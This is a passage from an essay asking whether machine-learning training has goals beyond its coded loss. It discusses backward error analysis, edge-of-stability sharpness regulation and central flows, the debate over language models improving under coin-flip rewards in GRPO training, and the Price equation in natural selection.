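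Writing the penalty into the loss does let the programmer double or delete it without changing the step size. In ordinary gradient descent, strengthening the penalty requires larger steps. The program with the written penalty also uses the penalty's slope to help determine each update. Calculating that slope made differentiation take 5 to 10 times as much computation for Smith and colleagues. Ordinary gradient descent instead follows a slope that goes out of date during each step, and the penalty describes the effect of doing so.

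That is a real difference, but it isn't obviously a difference in goals. In the receipts example, the average price returns to £1.17 from any starting price, although the loss in the code is lowest at £1.20. If a goal is the value that training returns to after a disturbance, the loss in the code gives slightly the wrong target. One could still call £1.20 the goal and the missing 3p an error, just as a torpedo that always passes slightly to the left of a ship is still aimed at the ship. The 3p is an error for an engineer who wants the price that minimises the loss, and who could get closer to it by reducing the learning rate. But an engineer who chooses a large learning rate because it improves accuracy on new data wants the deviation, and the code doesn't record which of these the engineer wants.

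There is also a reason not to call the modified loss the true goal. Backward error analysis is designed to find a problem that a flawed calculation solves well. If finding such a problem were enough to identify a goal, almost any consistent mistake would count as success at something else. Still, the modified loss is more than a description invented afterwards, because its formula predicts what will happen when someone changes the learning rate or the batch size. By Dennett's predictive standard, it has a stronger claim to be the goal than the original loss, at least for predicting the path gradient descent takes.

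But the modified loss includes only the first correction in a series. For θ²/2 with h = 0.1, its slope is 1.05θ, while the slope that reproduces every step exactly is about 1.0536θ. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability*, combined many of the later corrections into a single smooth path and found that this path sometimes does not follow the gradient of any loss. Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, add that several paths match a single step equally well if the correction may depend on where the step began. A more accurate description of training might therefore be less suitable as a goal, because it may not minimise any quantity. At high curvature the modified loss fails altogether, because a real step can jump across the bottom of a valley, where smooth descent on either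 loss would stop.

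## Gradient descent that holds curvature near a fixed level

If a valley in the loss curves steeply enough, each step of gradient descent carries the parameters across the bottom and further up the opposite side than where they started. A neural network's loss usually becomes more steeply curved during training. The curvature often rises to the level at which the steps become unstable, then stays close to it for the rest of the run instead of continuing to rise and ruining the training. This happens even though no part of the code refers to curvature.

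The unstable level is easy to find for the loss L = Sx²/2, where S is the curvature. The slope at x is Sx, so a step with learning rate η takes x to (1 − ηS)x. Every step therefore multiplies x by the same number. With η = 0.01 and a start at x = 1:

| Curvature S | Each step multiplies x by | x after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | −0.9 | 0.35 |
| 200 | −1 | 1.00 |
| 210 | −1.1 | 2.59 |

The minus sign means x crosses the minimum at every step. The oscillations shrink toward zero if S is below 2/η, which is 200 here, and grow without limit if S is above it.

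The café loss has a curvature of 5 in the direction in which the prices move, so the program becomes unstable at a learning rate of 0.4. At exactly 0.4, it starts with both prices at zero, jumps to £2 for tea and £4 for cakes, jumps back to zero and repeats this for ever, so the bill alternates between £0 and £10. The curvature is the same at every pair of prices, so moving to different prices can't make the program stable. In a neural network the curvature varies from place to place, so training can move to where it is low enough for the learning rate to be stable.

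### How the swings reduce the curvature

With many parameters, the curvature also depends on the direction, and researchers call the largest value the sharpness. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, followed the sharpness while training a Vision Transformer, a transformer that classifies images. They used part of the CIFAR-10 photographs, a squared-error loss, all the data at every step and a learning rate of 0.01, so the limit was 200. The sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900, and then a cycle began:

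1. The sharpness rises past 200.
2. The parameters swing back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, further each time.
3. The swings become so wide that the loss goes up.
4. The sharpness drops quickly to below 200.
5. The swings shrink, and the sharpness begins to climb again.

Around step 3,600 the curvature in a second direction reached 200, and the parameters began to swing along both directions at once. The loss kept falling over longer periods. Cohen and other researchers described this behaviour in many networks in 2021 and named it the edge of stability. Nobody has fully explained why the sharpness tends to rise, but researchers now understand the sudden drop in the fourth stage fairly well.

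The model that multiplies two numbers, a and b, to get 0.6 goes through a similar drop. At any perfect fit its sharpness is a² + b². Suppose that the learning rate is 0.5, so the limit is 4, and that training starts from a = 0.3 and b = 2.1. The product is 0.63, which is nearly right, but smooth descent from there would end at a perfect fit with a sharpness of 4.48. Gradient descent can't settle at that fit:

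| Step | Product ab | Loss | Sharpness where smooth descent would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.0005 | 4.48 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.0039 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.0279 | 4.36 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 0.0756 | 3.88 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.0105 | 3.49 |
| End | 0.60 | 0 | 3.45 |

The loss rises more than a hundredfold before it falls to zero. Each step multiplies the gap between a² and b² by 1 − η²e², where e is the error, ab − 0.6. Because the error is squared, the gap shrinks whether ab is too high or too low, and it shrinks fastest when the error is largest. For a product of 0.6, a smaller gap means a smaller a² + b². Once the sharpness has fallen below 4, the swings in ab die away.

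Cohen and colleagues give the general reason, building on an earlier analysis by Damian, Nichani and Lee. If the parameters are a distance x up the side of a valley with sharpness S, the loss is higher by about ½Sx². That extra loss is smaller where the valley is wider, so the slope on either side points partly towards a wider stretch. If w is a point on the valley floor and u is the direction across the valley, the slope at w + xu is approximately

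∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

The middle term changes sign from one side to the other, which produces the swings. The last term contains x², so it pushes in the same direction on both sides. While the parameters swing, each step also performs gradient descent on the sharpness, with a step size of ½ηx². Textbook analyses usually leave this term out, which is why they predict that training will fail.

### Descent with a ceiling

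The individual swings are erratic and hard to predict, so Cohen and colleagues modelled the average path instead. On average x is zero, but x² is not. If σ² is its average, the path follows

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

The only unknown is σ². Experiments had found that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, so σ² is set to the one value that holds the sharpness there. The resulting path is the central flow.

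Suppose the sharpness has reached its limit, the negative gradient of the loss is (3, 4), and the gradient of the sharpness is (0, 2). Following the negative gradient of the loss would raise the sharpness. With σ² = 4, the extra term cancels the second component of the movement and leaves (3, 0). The loss still falls, but at 9/25 of the rate it would without the extra term. If following the negative gradient of the loss would lower the sharpness, σ² is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow.

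The central flow is therefore smooth descent on the loss, with sharpness constrained to at most 2/η. The learning rate η sets both the speed of descent and this limit, so a larger rate speeds up training but restricts it to flatter regions.

Cohen and colleagues compared central flows with real training in six kinds of network. The flows generally stayed close to the real parameters for thousands of steps, whereas smooth descent without the ceiling drifted away once training reached the edge of stability. For the Vision Transformer, the central flow also predicted the average size of the swings and the smoothed loss curve. Descent on the modified loss that penalizes steep slopes matched real training slightly better than smooth descent did while curvature was below the limit, but it failed at the edge of stability.

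In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) ran similar comparisons on three networks. They started each flow at the real parameters at least several hundred steps before the sharpness reached its limit. The central flow stayed more than ten times closer than smooth descent to the centre of the real swings. In a longer run on one network, the central flow's error grew about tenfold when a second direction reached the limit and roughly doubled when a third did, but it remained over ten times more accurate than smooth descent.

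These predictions are good by the standards of neural network theory. But Cohen and colleagues derived the central flow informally and tested it on small networks trained on all their data at every step. The flow becomes less accurate at very large learning rates and is often less accurate for cross-entropy than for squared error. It also takes the ceiling from experiments, so it can't explain why training reaches that level.

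### A function of two consecutive points

In search of an explanation, Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, introduced a function that takes two sets of parameters, w and w′, instead of one:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

This edge coupling is the sum of the losses at the two points, w and w′, minus a multiple of the squared distance between them. Its slope with respect to w is zero exactly when one step of gradient descent from w lands on w′, and its slope with respect to w′ is zero exactly when a step from w′ lands on w. If both slopes are zero, either the two points are the same and training has stopped, or training alternates between them forever.

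The café program with a learning rate of 0.4 alternates in this way. When both prices are zero, the loss has a slope of (−5, −10) and the distance between (0, 0) and (2, 4) contributes a slope of (5, 10), so the two cancel. At £2 and £4, both slopes have the opposite sign and again cancel.

Regis and Chewi describe the edge coupling as a generalisation of the loss. The slope of the loss is zero wherever gradient descent stands still, and the slopes of the edge coupling also identify the two-step cycles. *Variational Structure at the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that changing the learning rate moves the cycles but not the points where gradient descent stands still. A description that includes the cycles therefore needs both the learning rate and the loss, which the edge coupling contains.

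The edge coupling includes the loss, but it isn't the real objective of training either, because gradient descent doesn't minimise it. To imitate training with a smooth path, Regis and Chewi had to descend the edge coupling with respect to the midpoint of w and w′ while climbing it with respect to the displacement between them. They also derived the central flow from a simplified version, in which the ceiling on sharpness determines the size of the swings. In both cases, the function that best describes training is one that training lowers in some directions and raises in others.

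Ordinary training programs don't compute the edge coupling or the central flow. Following a central flow requires repeatedly estimating the largest curvatures and how they change as the weights change, which takes so much computation that Cohen and colleagues could do it only for small networks.

### Regulation without a stored setting

Training returns the sharpness to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, much as a thermostat returns a room to a set temperature. When the sharpness rises above this limit, the oscillations grow until they bring it back down. Litman also describes runs in which a large learning rate causes the sharpness to fall at first and then climb back to 2/η.

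However, the swings only push the sharpness down, so it rises from below the limit only if the loss becomes sharper as training descends it. The two-number model has no such tendency near its solutions, and its sharpness stays at 3.45 although its limit is 4. A better comparison is an air conditioner in a hot country, which keeps a room at 20 degrees because the weather keeps warming it, but would let the room fall to 10 degrees on a cold day.

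In networks whose sharpness keeps rising, the regulation meets Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's standard for purposeful behaviour, because the remaining error controls what happens next. Regis and Chewi write the loop as a pair of equations like those for predators and prey. Excess sharpness makes the swings grow, as plentiful prey makes predators multiply, and the swings then reduce the excess. The excess averages zero over a full cycle.

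Changing the learning rate also changes the level. Litman trained one network for 4,000 steps at each of four learning rates, starting from the same point each time. In each run, the average curvature along the steps, with longer steps counting for more, approached 2/η. The level depends on the update rule too. Regis and Chewi found that with Adam at its usual settings, the limit is 38/η and applies to the curvature after Adam has rescaled each parameter.

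The ceiling on sharpness also helps predict the path of training. Once sharpness reaches the ceiling, a prediction that assumes only that training descends the loss will be wrong, but adding the ceiling makes it roughly right.

By contrast, the regulation fails the representation test. The Vision Transformer's training program stored the learning rate, 0.01, but did not need to calculate that 2/0.01 is 200 or measure the sharpness, whereas a thermostat has a dial that represents its target temperature.

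Philosophers have argued over a similar machine, the governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. Two weighted arms hang from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, they drop and open the valve. An engineer could do the same job with a computer that measured the speed, compared it with the desired speed and calculated how far to move the valve. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that Watt's device doesn't measure or calculate anything in this way and contains no representations. Instead, the arms and the engine continuously affect each other. He thought that minds might work this way too, a view he later condensed into the slogan "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" in *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998).

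William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed, because it varies with the speed and the valve linkage uses it. If so, the swings in training might represent something as well. Their size reflects how far the sharpness has been above the limit and for how long. It doesn't track the current sharpness, since the swings keep growing while the sharpness is above the limit and are widest just as it falls back to the limit. This information has an effect, because wider swings push the sharpness down harder.

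Even if Bechtel is right, the angle of the arms represents the engine's actual speed, not the desired speed. The desired speed depends on the weights, the lengths of the arms and how they connect to the valve. Likewise, the level of 200 depends on the learning rate and the form of the update rule, and no part of the program represents it. A test that requires a representation of the goal itself would therefore exclude both the governor and the sharpness limit.

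The governor still has a stronger claim to a goal than the sharpness limit does, because someone built the governor to keep the speed steady and would mend it if the speed began to drift. Nobody designed gradient descent to hold the sharpness at 2/η, and people used it for decades before anyone noticed that it did. "Keep the sharpness at 2/η" describes what training does, but neither the program nor the programmer was following that rule. The sharpness itself does help to cause the behaviour, because it determines whether the swings grow.

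### Is the regulation only a by-product?

Someone who thinks the stated loss is the goal can reply that training just follows the slope of the loss, and that the regulation results from large steps. With small enough steps, the sharpness never reaches 2/η and the cycle doesn't begin.

Litman's work supports this reply. If a step has length d and the average curvature along it is r, the loss changes by

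−½d²(2/η − r)

The loss therefore falls if r is below 2/η and rises if r is above it. The total decrease over all the steps is limited because the loss can't fall below some lowest value. Suppose that η is 0.01 and the loss can fall by at most 1. If the squared lengths of the steps add up to 0.1, the average curvature along them, weighted by squared length, must be at least 180. If they add up to 1, it must be at least 198. A program that keeps taking sizeable steps can't stay in flat regions, because the loss would have to fall below its lowest value.

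This argument uses only the update rule and the lowest possible loss, so it needs no second objective. It doesn't determine how long training will spend near the limit, and it places no constraint on a run that settles early. It explains why curvature must approach 2/η if large movements continue, while Cohen and colleagues explain how the swings stop curvature from going much higher.

The fact that the regulation of sharpness follows from the update rule doesn't settle whether it is a goal, because the fall in the loss follows from the update rule too. The two also conflict at the edge of stability, and reducing the loss doesn't always take priority. In the third stage of the cycle, the swings that bring the sharpness down also raise the loss. The central flow removes the part of the descent that would push the sharpness above the ceiling, which reduced the speed by almost two thirds in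 the example with (3, 4). Since the regulation can hold back the fall in the loss, "by-product" is an odd name for it.

It may be better to call the ceiling a constraint. A lorry with a speed limiter set to 90 kilometres an hour may spend all day at 90. Its speed returns to 90 after every hill, changes if a mechanic resets the limiter, and is easy to predict, but the driver's goal is to get to Lyon. The lorry stays at 90 because the driver would like to go faster and the limiter prevents it. Similarly, the sharpness stays at 2/η because descending the loss would otherwise raise it further. On this view, a quantity can pass the return, intervention and prediction tests because something keeps pushing it against a limit, so passing them isn't enough to make it a goal.

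The comparison suits plain gradient descent, where the ceiling slows the central flow's progress at each moment, but it suits other update rules less well. Cohen and colleagues also studied RMSProp, which is Adam without the running average of slopes. RMSProp adjusts its steps to the sharpness, so it can take longer steps in flatter regions. When they removed the push towards flatter regions from its central flow, the loss fell more slowly over the long run. Here the regulation helps to lower the loss, as if the limiter saved enough fuel to get the lorry to Lyon sooner. The regulation therefore looks like a means to the goal, which would still be the loss.

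But at a large enough learning rate, training may not end at the lowest loss. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) analyses a case equivalent to gradient descent on the loss (x² − 1)²/4, which is zero at x = 1 and has a curvature of 2 there. The limit is therefore a learning rate of 1. At a rate of 1.1, a program that starts at 1.001 moves away from the minimum and ends up alternating between about 0.81 and 1.12, where the loss is 0.028 and 0.015. After a small nudge, it returns to the same two values, so the cycle passes the return test that the minimum fails. An engineer could still call the cycle an error, like the missing 3p in the receipts example, but that defines the goal by what the engineer intended, not by what the program does.

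## Language models that improve when trained on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with rewards decided by coin flips, to see how much it matters that rewards go to correct answers. The model was from Qwen, a family of language models developed by the Chinese company Alibaba. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. The coin flips contained no information about mathematics, and researchers still disagree about where the improvement came from.

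### How GRPO turns scores into updates

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes an answer and a program checks it, for example by comparing the final number with an answer key. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The stated objective is the expected reward, which here is the probability that an answer passes, averaged over the questions. The model could write too many different answers for anyone to calculate this exactly, so training relies on samples.

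Shao and colleagues used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method with four stages:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, 16 in their runs.
2. The program scores each answer.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The update raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage, and lowers the probability of the tokens in answers with a negative one.

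*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four answers with rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, whose advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be 1.73 and the others' would be −0.58 each. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

Engineers usually spread one large batch of answers over several updates, eight in these runs. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. GRPO therefore divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer. If r is this ratio and A is the advantage, the coded objective for the token is

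min(r × A, clip(r) × A)

Here clip(r) equals r when r is between 0.8 and 1.2, and otherwise equals the nearer limit. Once a rewarded token has become 20% more likely, increasing its probability further adds nothing to the objective, so its gradient is zero. The same happens once a penalised token has become 20% less likely. Clipping comes from the earlier method PPO and is meant to stop the model changing too much in response to one batch.

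The stated objective contains no such limit. It also leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which affects what the model learns too. Improving from 50% to 51% on one question would add as much to the expected reward as improving from 1% to 2% on another. But with very large groups, GRPO weights the harder question about five times as heavily, because its scores vary less and the program divides by a smaller number. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, mention a variant of GRPO that omits the division.

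The value of the coded objective doesn't measure the model's progress. Just after the model writes its answers, every ratio is 1 and the advantages in each group add up to zero. If each answer counts equally, the objective is therefore zero whether the model got 1 answer right or 15. The update depends on the objective's slope, as it does with cross-entropy.

### Why coin flips should cancel out

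If a coin flip decides every reward, every model has an expected reward of one half, no matter how good it is at mathematics, so the stated objective is flat. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues point out in their reply to Shao and colleagues that the true gradient is exactly zero, so performance averaged over many runs should not change.

Suppose the model samples two answers to a question and a coin flip decides whether each is rewarded. Half the time the rewards match and the model doesn't change. A quarter of the time only the first answer is rewarded, so training makes its tokens more likely and the second answer's less likely. In the remaining quarter the reverse happens, so the updates cancel on average.

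Shao and colleagues point out that GRPO subtracts the group mean, so with coin-flip rewards it penalises about as many answers as it rewards. If the model is already fairly good, most answers in both sets are correct, so the fact that most rewarded answers are correct does not explain why the model improves.

The model still changes when the average push is zero, because each update moves it in some direction by chance. After hundreds of updates, it may be a long way from where it started. One run could improve by luck, but improvement in run after run would need another explanation.

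### What happened to Qwen, Llama and OLMo

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics, for 300 steps. They left out the KL penalty, so no term in the objective penalised the model for moving away from its starting point. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, on which it scored 49.4% before this training.

| What earned a reward | Change on MATH-500, in points |
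|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | +27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the original model gave most often | +24.1 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | +13.8 |

The model also made large gains, although at different speeds, when answers were rewarded with a probability of 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 instead of 0.5. With a probability of zero the model didn't change, because all the answers in each group then got the same reward.

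Other families of models responded differently. Correct rewards clearly improved OLMo2, from the Allen Institute for AI, but coin flips left its scores roughly flat. Meta's Llama models gained little from coin flips or got worse. Even for Qwen, the improvement depended on the test. Coin flips added 10.2 points on the 2024 edition of AIME, a difficult school competition. On the 2025 edition, which appeared after all these models were released, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

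Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior that could explain the difference between models. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers. It couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output, often accurately. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of the answers without code. After training on random rewards, it wrote code in 95.6% of its answers. Llama and the basic OLMo2 model wrote little or no code, and a version of OLMo2 that nearly always wrote code was less accurate with it than without.

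Writing more code can't be the whole explanation. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, the increase in the share with code from 65% to 95.6% would have raised the score to about 59.5%, accounting for less than half of the improvement. The model also tended to repeat itself, and when Shao and colleagues rewarded answers only for avoiding repetition, its scores also rose.

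Small prompt changes brought out the better behaviour without any training. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4%. Adding a paragraph of meaningless Latin filler text to the prompt raised it to 68.8%, close to the 70.8% it reached after training with coin-flip rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training which supposedly improves reasoning should at least beat better prompting.

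### How clipping could favour likely tokens

Shao and colleagues suggested that the push comes from clipping. Suppose that a token is in a rewarded answer half the time and in a penalised one half the time, with advantages of 1 and −1. Its average contribution to the coded objective depends on how far its probability has moved since the model wrote the answer:

| Ratio r | If rewarded | If penalised | Average |
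|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.8 | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | −1.3 | −0.05 |

Clipping leaves the average at zero inside the 20% limits but makes it fall below zero outside them. Without clipping, every average would be zero. A token whose probability has risen by more than 20% can still be pushed down but not up, so on balance its probability tends to fall back. Under random rewards, the stated objective is therefore flat, but the coded one slightly rewards staying close to the model that generated the latest batch.

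This preference varies with a token's probability. In one batch, a token with a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.60 before clipping stops the push, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. The limits reset with each batch, but the rare token would still need about 22 batches to reach 0.50, unless some updates overshot the limit. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never holds it down and can only help it recover after a fall below 0.68.

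So clipping should favour what the model already tends to write. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* quotes the developers of another training method, who had found that clipping's upper limit made it hard for unlikely tokens to become likely when the rewards were correct. The habits that clipping protects in Qwen include writing code, which helps it, but other models may have no such habit to strengthen.

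A weakness of this argument is that the tokens at 0.50 and 0.01 can also fall by 20%, so more room to move does not by itself favour the likely token. The asymmetry is clear only for tokens so likely that their upper limit exceeds 1.

Shao and colleagues tested the idea by removing clipping in three ways. One way was to delete it from the code. The other two changed the batch sizes so that each batch of answers was used for only one update, which keeps every ratio at 1. Only the runs with clipping improved consistently. But the runs with altered batch sizes made an eighth as many updates, so they had less chance to change. The runs with clipping deleted varied wildly, and some ended with high scores.

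Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, from June 2025. In the abstract they revised in February 2026 for publication at the machine learning conference ICML, they present clipping as the explanation. By then other researchers had found evidence against this explanation.

### Rival explanations

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the training several times with nearly the same settings and got almost the opposite result. Scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of the signal was at least 17 times larger than clipping's contribution.

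That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because random pushes partly cancel over many updates while a steady bias accumulates. If each random push were 17 times as large as the bias, the accumulated bias would match the typical net effect of the random pushes after about 17², or 289, updates, and a run of 300 steps has at least that many.

Chen and colleagues concluded that clipping changes how varied a model's answers are but does not make them better. They measured variety by entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few answers. Entropy fell in the runs with clipping and rose in those without it, and scores could improve in either case. Lower entropy can also accompany worse results. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training on entirely wrong labels reduced both entropy and accuracy.

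Oertell and colleagues compared how several update rules respond to coin-flip rewards. Qwen's performance stayed flat with RLOO, which follows an unbiased estimate of the stated objective's gradient, and with a related method called REBEL, though both improved it when the rewards were correct. With PPO and GRPO, coin-flip rewards could change performance considerably, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. In a separate test without a language model, a program chose repeatedly between two equally good options. GRPO made it drift towards whichever option had been more likely at the start, while the plain method did not. These results support the idea that GRPO's departures from the stated objective matter, but not that they reliably help.

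Memorization may explain much of the gain. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama completed 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen completed none. Qwen's original training data presumably included many of the MATH-500 problems, perhaps with their solutions.

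Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They also found that Qwen's starting score on MATH-500 was misleadingly low because its developers' standard chat format, which puts markers around each message, made the model perform much worse before this training. Much of the apparent gain only brought the model back to the level it reached without the format.

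Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside the network for memorized answers. As Qwen trained on incorrect rewards, it assigned higher probability to the right answers to MATH-500 problems but became worse at predicting the text of the problems. They traced the retrieval of stored answers to a few middle layers, and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting particular neurons there. On LiveMathBench, Qwen improved only slightly, and on the same problems whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues think better formatting may explain this smaller gain.

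Chen and colleagues doubt that memorisation is the main cause, because coin-flip rewards also improved QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, and a Llama model trained on a stronger model's answers. Without clipping, the Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients grew too large and its performance collapsed. A smaller Qwen model, which might also have memorised the test, did not gain as much. But Chen and colleagues also report that both the original Llama and the stronger model showed contamination on MATH-500, so this comparison doesn't rule out memorisation.

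Their alternative explanation is that strong models suffer less from misdirected rewards. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, replacing correct rewards with coin flips reduces the total advantage of the correct answers by an average of n(G − n)/G, before division by the standard deviation. For a group of 16, the reduction is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But correct rewards would have given those answers a total advantage of exactly n(G − n)/G, so coin flips leave them with zero on average, whether the model is strong or weak. The formula helps to explain why the scores of strong models fluctuate less during training, but not why they rise.

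### The same coin flips, two different models

Mao and colleagues avoided the problem of memorised tests by using newly generated arithmetic questions. They tested OLMo2, whose developers have released copies of the model from many points in its original training. A copy from the end of general training on web text got 2.5% of the questions right. One from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun to use more carefully chosen data, got 13.5%.

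Both copies trained on the same answers with the same coin-flip rewards. When the later copy had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, and the earlier copy gained 2.9. When the earlier copy had written them, the later copy gained 4.5 points and the earlier copy 0.6. Since both copies received the same rewards for the same text, the difference between their gains must come from the models themselves.

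In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real questions. When they also removed the instruction, no run got above 23%. They suggest that the instruction prompts the model to do something useful, which random rewards then sometimes reinforce.

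These results show that a large gain requires neither memorised answers nor a special feature of Qwen, but not that coin flips are a dependable way to train. Across twelve copies from the later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points on average. Picking the best of 32 runs also requires an answer key, so the choice uses information about correctness that the rewards left out.

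Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. Memorization and formatting probably explain a good part of Qwen's improvement on MATH-500, since the improvement was much smaller on newer tests. Clipping looks less likely to be the main cause, because models can improve without it and sometimes get worse when it is used.

### A goal that every model meets equally well

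Each update uses the reward to compute every advantage, and without the reward the model would not change. Ordinary supervised training, by contrast, can update the model without the loss value. The reward would be the goal of training if being used at every step were enough to make it one.

But the reward could not direct the model towards correct answers. Mao and colleagues prove that replacing the answer key with a different one would leave the probability of every possible training run unchanged. The coin flips help cause the changes in the model, but they don't make improvement more likely than decline.

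Many pairs of prices fit the café bill equally well. Coin-flip rewards are the extreme case, because every possible model earns the same expected reward. The result of training therefore depends entirely on other things, such as the original model, the prompts, the update rule or luck.

If the stated goal is expected reward, training can neither pursue it nor miss it, because every model has an expected reward of one half. If the goal is correct answers, Qwen got closer to it, even though the rewards contained no information about which answers were correct. This suggests that the improvement came from tendencies already present in the model or the training procedure.

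Being part of the coded objective doesn't make something the purpose of training. The coded objective is a candidate for the real goal because it isn't flat, but averaged over the coin flips, it only penalizes moving more than 20% from the latest batch. Engineers add that limit to keep training stable, and no one trains a model for the sake of it, though it is as much a part of the code as the reward is.

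The coded objective also changes too often to be a convincing goal for the whole run. With each batch, the program replaces the answers, the advantages and the old probabilities used to compute the ratios, so each version of the objective lasts for eight updates. Any explanation of why engineers use these versions one after another has to mention the expected reward, which isn't in any of them.

Despite these results, correct answers could still sometimes be the goal when the rewards are correct. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments with rewards between fully correct and random. If a checker accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones, the useful fraction of the signal is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Reversing the rewards on 40% of questions leaves only a fifth of the signal, but Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean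 rewards. At 50%, where no signal is left, it didn't learn. For that model, changing what earned a reward changed the result, as the intervention test requires.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same test gives a clear result only if one looks beyond the MATH-500 score. Training with correct rewards raised that score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than training with coin flips, but the difference was larger on new arithmetic problems. With coin flips, the model came to write code in nearly every answer, whereas with correct rewards its use of code rose sharply at first and then declined as it became better at solving problems in words. Someone who had run only the training with correct rewards would probably have attributed the whole 29.1-point gain to those rewards.

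## Natural selection, where nothing computes fitness

When researchers trained Qwen using coin flips as rewards, a program computed a reward for every answer, although the reward measured nothing of interest. In natural selection, by contrast, populations change because some organisms survive and reproduce better than others, but nothing in nature scores the organisms or works out which changes would raise the score. Biologists still say that selection favours high fitness, and some describe it as a kind of optimisation. If that description is right, a process can have a goal without a loss function.

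### The Price equation

Suppose half the stick insects in a wood are 11 centimetres long and half are 10. They reproduce without mating, as some stick insects do, and daughters grow as long as their mothers. Each long insect leaves three offspring, each short one leaves one, and then the parents die. An insect's relative fitness is its number of offspring divided by the population average, which is two, so it is 1.5 for the long insects and 0.5 for the short ones. The long insects' share of the population rises from 50% to 75%, and the average length rises from 10.5 centimetres to 10.75.

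This rise of 0.25 equals the covariance of relative fitness and length, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. The covariance is the average of each insect's relative fitness times its length (10.75), minus average relative fitness times average length (1 × 10.5).

Offspring can also differ from their parents. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, covers both kinds of change. Frank (2025), in *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning*, writes it as

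change in the average trait = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

Here w is relative fitness, θ is the trait, Δθ is the offspring's trait value minus its parent's, and E is the average over the parents. If poor food left every daughter 0.1 centimetres shorter than her mother, the second term would be −0.1 and the average length would rise by only 0.15 centimetres.

The Price equation is true of any population because it only rearranges the definition of a change in an average. It doesn't require reproduction, and *The Price Equation Program* (Frank, 2018) treats it as a description of the change between any two sets of things. If a shop sells most of its small shoes, the average size of the remaining shoes rises by the covariance between a shoe's size and its relative chance of still being on the shelf. This rise doesn't imply that anything was aiming for a larger average size.

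### A score that comes after the result

In the stick insect example, the fitness values came from counting offspring. According to Frank, the equation defines a type's relative fitness as its new share divided by its old share, here 0.75/0.5. If a falling branch had killed most of the short insects' young, for reasons unrelated to length, the calculation would have been the same. The equation therefore can't be used to identify a case in which the fitter type lost, because "fitter" means only that the type's share increased.

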